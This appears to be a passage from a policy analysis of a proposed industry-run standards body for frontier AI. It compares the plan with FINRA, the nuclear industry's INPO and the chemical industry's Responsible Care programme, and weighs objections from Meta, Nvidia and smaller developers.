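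Certifying auditors would fill the gap in the accord, but probably too late for the accord's first deadline. If the Authority starts work in early 2027, the signatories will already have chosen their auditors, and the Authority may find it awkward to reject one that a founding company has hired.

It is still unclear whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI does some of this work now, but some members of the group planning the Authority think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to supplement them. The two bodies have not settled how they would divide the work. A company could publicise the more favourable result if both test for the same dangers, and a danger that each body leaves to the other would go untested.

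OpenAI publicly supports a stronger CAISI. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it also backs Appia, an effort to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. The Authority might therefore become one of several bodies writing overlapping rules.

Membership is also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round, although their models could qualify later. The reported tasks do not include Hassabis's idea of coordinating a slowdown. Without a government in charge, this would be more likely than any of those tasks to break antitrust law.

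The people being discussed for the body's senior posts have strong credentials, but there are questions about their independence. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, to be chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser.

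Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes might have to advise on the qualifications that METR must meet, and Christiano might have to advise on rules for OpenAI, which the foundation partly owns. They could step aside from such decisions, but few people have their expertise. The planners had not yet contacted all the possible advisers.

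### How FINRA gets its power

Hassabis's model for a standards body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it and have representatives on its board, but its power comes from federal law.

The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer do that business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

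The threat of expulsion matters because a fine, such as California's penalty for AI developers, can be too small to deter a large company. A brokerage that could easily pay a $5 million fine has far more to fear from expulsion, which would end its business.

FINRA has compulsory membership and federal supervision, but these do not guarantee that it is strict. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn reports that, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it based the count on public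 records.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must take part** | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer selling in the US | Undecided |
| **Strongest penalty** | Expulsion from the business | Eventually, no access to the US market | None announced |
| **Supervisor** | The SEC | The federal government | None |
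| **Who pays** | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Not reported |

An AI developer that the Authority expelled could keep selling its models. If a model earns $1 billion a month, a company that skipped a 30-day test could gain about $1 billion by releasing it a month earlier. If the Authority had a 50% chance of noticing, expulsion would deter the company only if it cost more than $2 billion in lost business. Large customers, insurers or governments could impose that cost by insisting on certified models, but no certificate exists yet.

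The Authority can't easily copy FINRA's penalties by contract. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private body with no agency behind it would be in a weaker position, and rivals that jointly shut out a competitor risk an antitrust suit.

FINRA mainly polices how brokers behave and rarely approves new investment products, as 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026) notes. Hassabis's body would instead examine each important product before its release, which is closer to how the US government handles new medicines.

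### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They understood that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

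The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know how a well-run control room looks and where a careless crew might skip steps. INPO grades the plant and gives its report to the management, not the public. It also tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, so an executive with a poor grade has to face peers whose own companies could suffer from an accident there.

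Financial incentives strengthen this pressure. The operators' own insurance company requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to a maximum that now exceeds $100 million per reactor. An operator with ten reactors could therefore owe over $1 billion for another operator's mistake. The law thus creates what Askell and colleagues call shared downside.

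Peer pressure alone was not always enough, and INPO had no power to shut a plant down. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

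Safety improved greatly after INPO began its work. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The improvement was not all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO and the NRC also didn't catch every problem. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

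### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry also had a disaster to learn from. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept a set of principles and work towards codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning.

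In its first decade, the association relied mainly on companies' reports about their own progress. It did not require outside inspections or expel members that fell behind. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while doing very little.

In their 2000 study *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested what the programme had achieved. They used government records of toxic emissions from several thousand American plants between 1987 and 1996, starting before the programme began. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, because a large plant usually pollutes more than a small one, however careful it is.

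King and Lenox found that the companies that joined polluted more for their size and sector than those that stayed out. Members did reduce their pollution, but no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they were slower. Someone who looked only at members would have seen emissions fall and might have credited the programme.

The dirtier companies had a good reason to join. If customers can't see how much each company pollutes and trust all members equally, a dirty company gains much more from membership than a clean one, whose reputation is already good. Without inspections, membership demands equally little of both. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industries' programmes in 2003 and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped to keep dirtier companies out.

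Later evidence is more mixed. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies that tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. The first, covering 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The second, covering 1988 to 2005, found that membership cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

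These results may be compatible. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code might help managers do what is already in their interest but not persuade them to make sacrifices. If the same is true of AI, a voluntary standard could do more to stop agents from deleting a customer's files than to make a company delay a profitable model.

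The trade association tightened the programme in the mid-2000s by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The studies above mostly cover the years before that change, so they are evidence against unchecked promises but not against every kind of self-regulation.

### Whether AI companies resemble either industry

The two programmes differed in what happened to members that ignored the rules. Fear alone doesn't explain why one was much stronger, because both followed a disaster.

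| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers in the 1990s | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside inspection** | Regular, at every plant | Not required | By invitation, mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Price of ignoring the rules** | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible action by the NRC | Almost none | Mostly bad publicity |
| **Regulator in the background** | Can shut any plant | Enforces pollution law, not the programme | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU |
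| **Damage from another firm's disaster** | Severe, partly fixed by law | Mainly to reputation | Probably severe, but uncertain |
| **Competition between members** | Little | Considerable | Intense |

AI companies share some of the damage when one of them gets into trouble. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 because it hoped to avoid the same treatment, Axios reports. But a scandal can also send a company's customers to its rivals. When utilities founded INPO, by contrast, most had local monopolies. A utility in Georgia couldn't win households in Pennsylvania by taking less care with its reactors, and utilities lost nothing by showing each other how they ran their plants.

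The biggest obstacle to an AI version of INPO, the US nuclear industry's standards body, is that inspectors would learn their competitors' secrets. Engineers from OpenAI and Google could probably judge Anthropic's precautions better than almost anyone, but they would also learn how it trains its models. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, but they lack some of that expertise and can't apply the peer pressure that worked on nuclear executives. They also have a weaker basis for their judgments, because AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, while INPO's inspectors could compare a plant with dozens of others doing much the same job.

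AI companies have one advantage over the chemical makers, which is that there are only a few frontier developers. Each can watch the others closely, and it is obvious when one doesn't take part. The chemical association had well over a hundred members making thousands of products.

The companies could create some of the missing conditions themselves. They could agree to regular inspections, publish the results and form a joint insurance fund that charges careless members more. Such insurance would be hard to price because nobody has good data on rare AI disasters. But even a rough grade that changed a member's premium by tens of millions of dollars would give the Authority more influence than a certificate with no consequences. The companies can't create the last part of the nuclear system, a regulator with the power to shut them down, because only a government can appoint one.

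### Opposition from Meta, Nvidia and smaller developers

Trump phoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg raised his objections to the White House version. One source said he opposed the plan. Another said he didn't ask Trump to drop it but argued that its leaders should share the president's preference for light regulation, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). In September, CNN's sources described the companies' own talks and again identified Zuckerberg as an opponent, according to Hadas Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

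张 reports that Zuckerberg argued publicly in August that delaying a model by even a month would seriously endanger America's lead over China. This exaggerates how much a 30-day test would reduce that lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and release a new model every three months. If every release comes a month later, their public models are five months ahead instead of six. The delays don't accumulate, because companies can keep training the next model during the test. They could also run the test while they finish other preparations. The objection is stronger if a model fails the test and needs long repairs, although in that case the test has found a problem.

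Zuckerberg does not oppose all shared rules. He began thinking about what became the White House accord at a state dinner the week before its signing, according to Ashley Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, whereas a common body might test Meta's models against standards its competitors wrote.

Huang's public remarks were about the warnings behind the plan. On 14 September he called predictions that AI will destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". Nvidia stands to lose from anything that slows its customers down, but that doesn't make him wrong about the science. His argument doesn't address the case for testing models that might help with cyberattacks, which have already happened.

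Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the leaders write them. Even rules that treat everyone alike can favour large firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but 10% if it were $200 million.

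Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which addresses much of this concern. But the rules would still fall hardest on a small company just as it caught up with the leaders, and the leaders would help decide which models count as frontier models.

Open-weight developers may have little say while the Authority writes its first standards, and those standards could assume control over released models that these developers don't have. A rule that companies must watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model makes sense for ChatGPT, but it would effectively ban open-weight models.

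Leaving open-weight developers out of the standards body would be no better for safety. Hassabis warned in July that dangerous abilities could reach open models within 18 months. The same month, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models. The reasonable course is to give open-weight developers seats on the board, as Hassabis proposed, and to write tests they can meet before release, when they still control the model. Chinese developers would have little reason to accept the results unless the US or another large market required them to.

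### Speed now and law later

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies have the staff, computers and knowledge that a government lacks. Hassabis wants the body to revise its tests about every three months, which few legislatures could do. The body would start by consulting the companies, then develop its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Industry funding would let it hire people who might not accept a government salary.

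Recent events in Washington support this argument. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body might be steadier. It could also freely hire people from AI companies, which would make it more expert but less independent.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane compares the companies' joint work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Airlines do share a great deal of safety information, but they do it under a federal agency that can ground their planes. That makes aviation a better argument for the version of the Authority that the White House abandoned.

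Critics doubt that companies can judge themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" because of the conflicts of interest, and Bill Gates has said it is not enough for AI. An independent majority on the board would reduce the problem but not remove it. The companies could still cut the budget or leave, whereas FINRA's members can't leave without giving up their business.

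A private body could also delay legislation by making the problem look solved. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about a risk by creating a new institution, 李 reports. Sacks treats the delay as an advantage, and says the film industry's ratings succeeded because they kept the government from interfering more heavily. But unclear film ratings do limited harm, so the film industry's experience is weak evidence about a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

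Voluntary standards can also prepare the way for a law, because lawmakers could adopt tests that the Authority had already tried. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start on practical grounds but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, with independent auditors checking whether companies comply.

Hassabis's proposal has the two stages but no date for the second, which would begin once the tests had proved effective, and it does not specify who would decide whether they had. If the companies decide, they can delay regulation for as long as they like by finding more faults in the tests. A fixed date set by a legislature would prevent this. If the Authority set its own deadline, its members could vote to postpone it.
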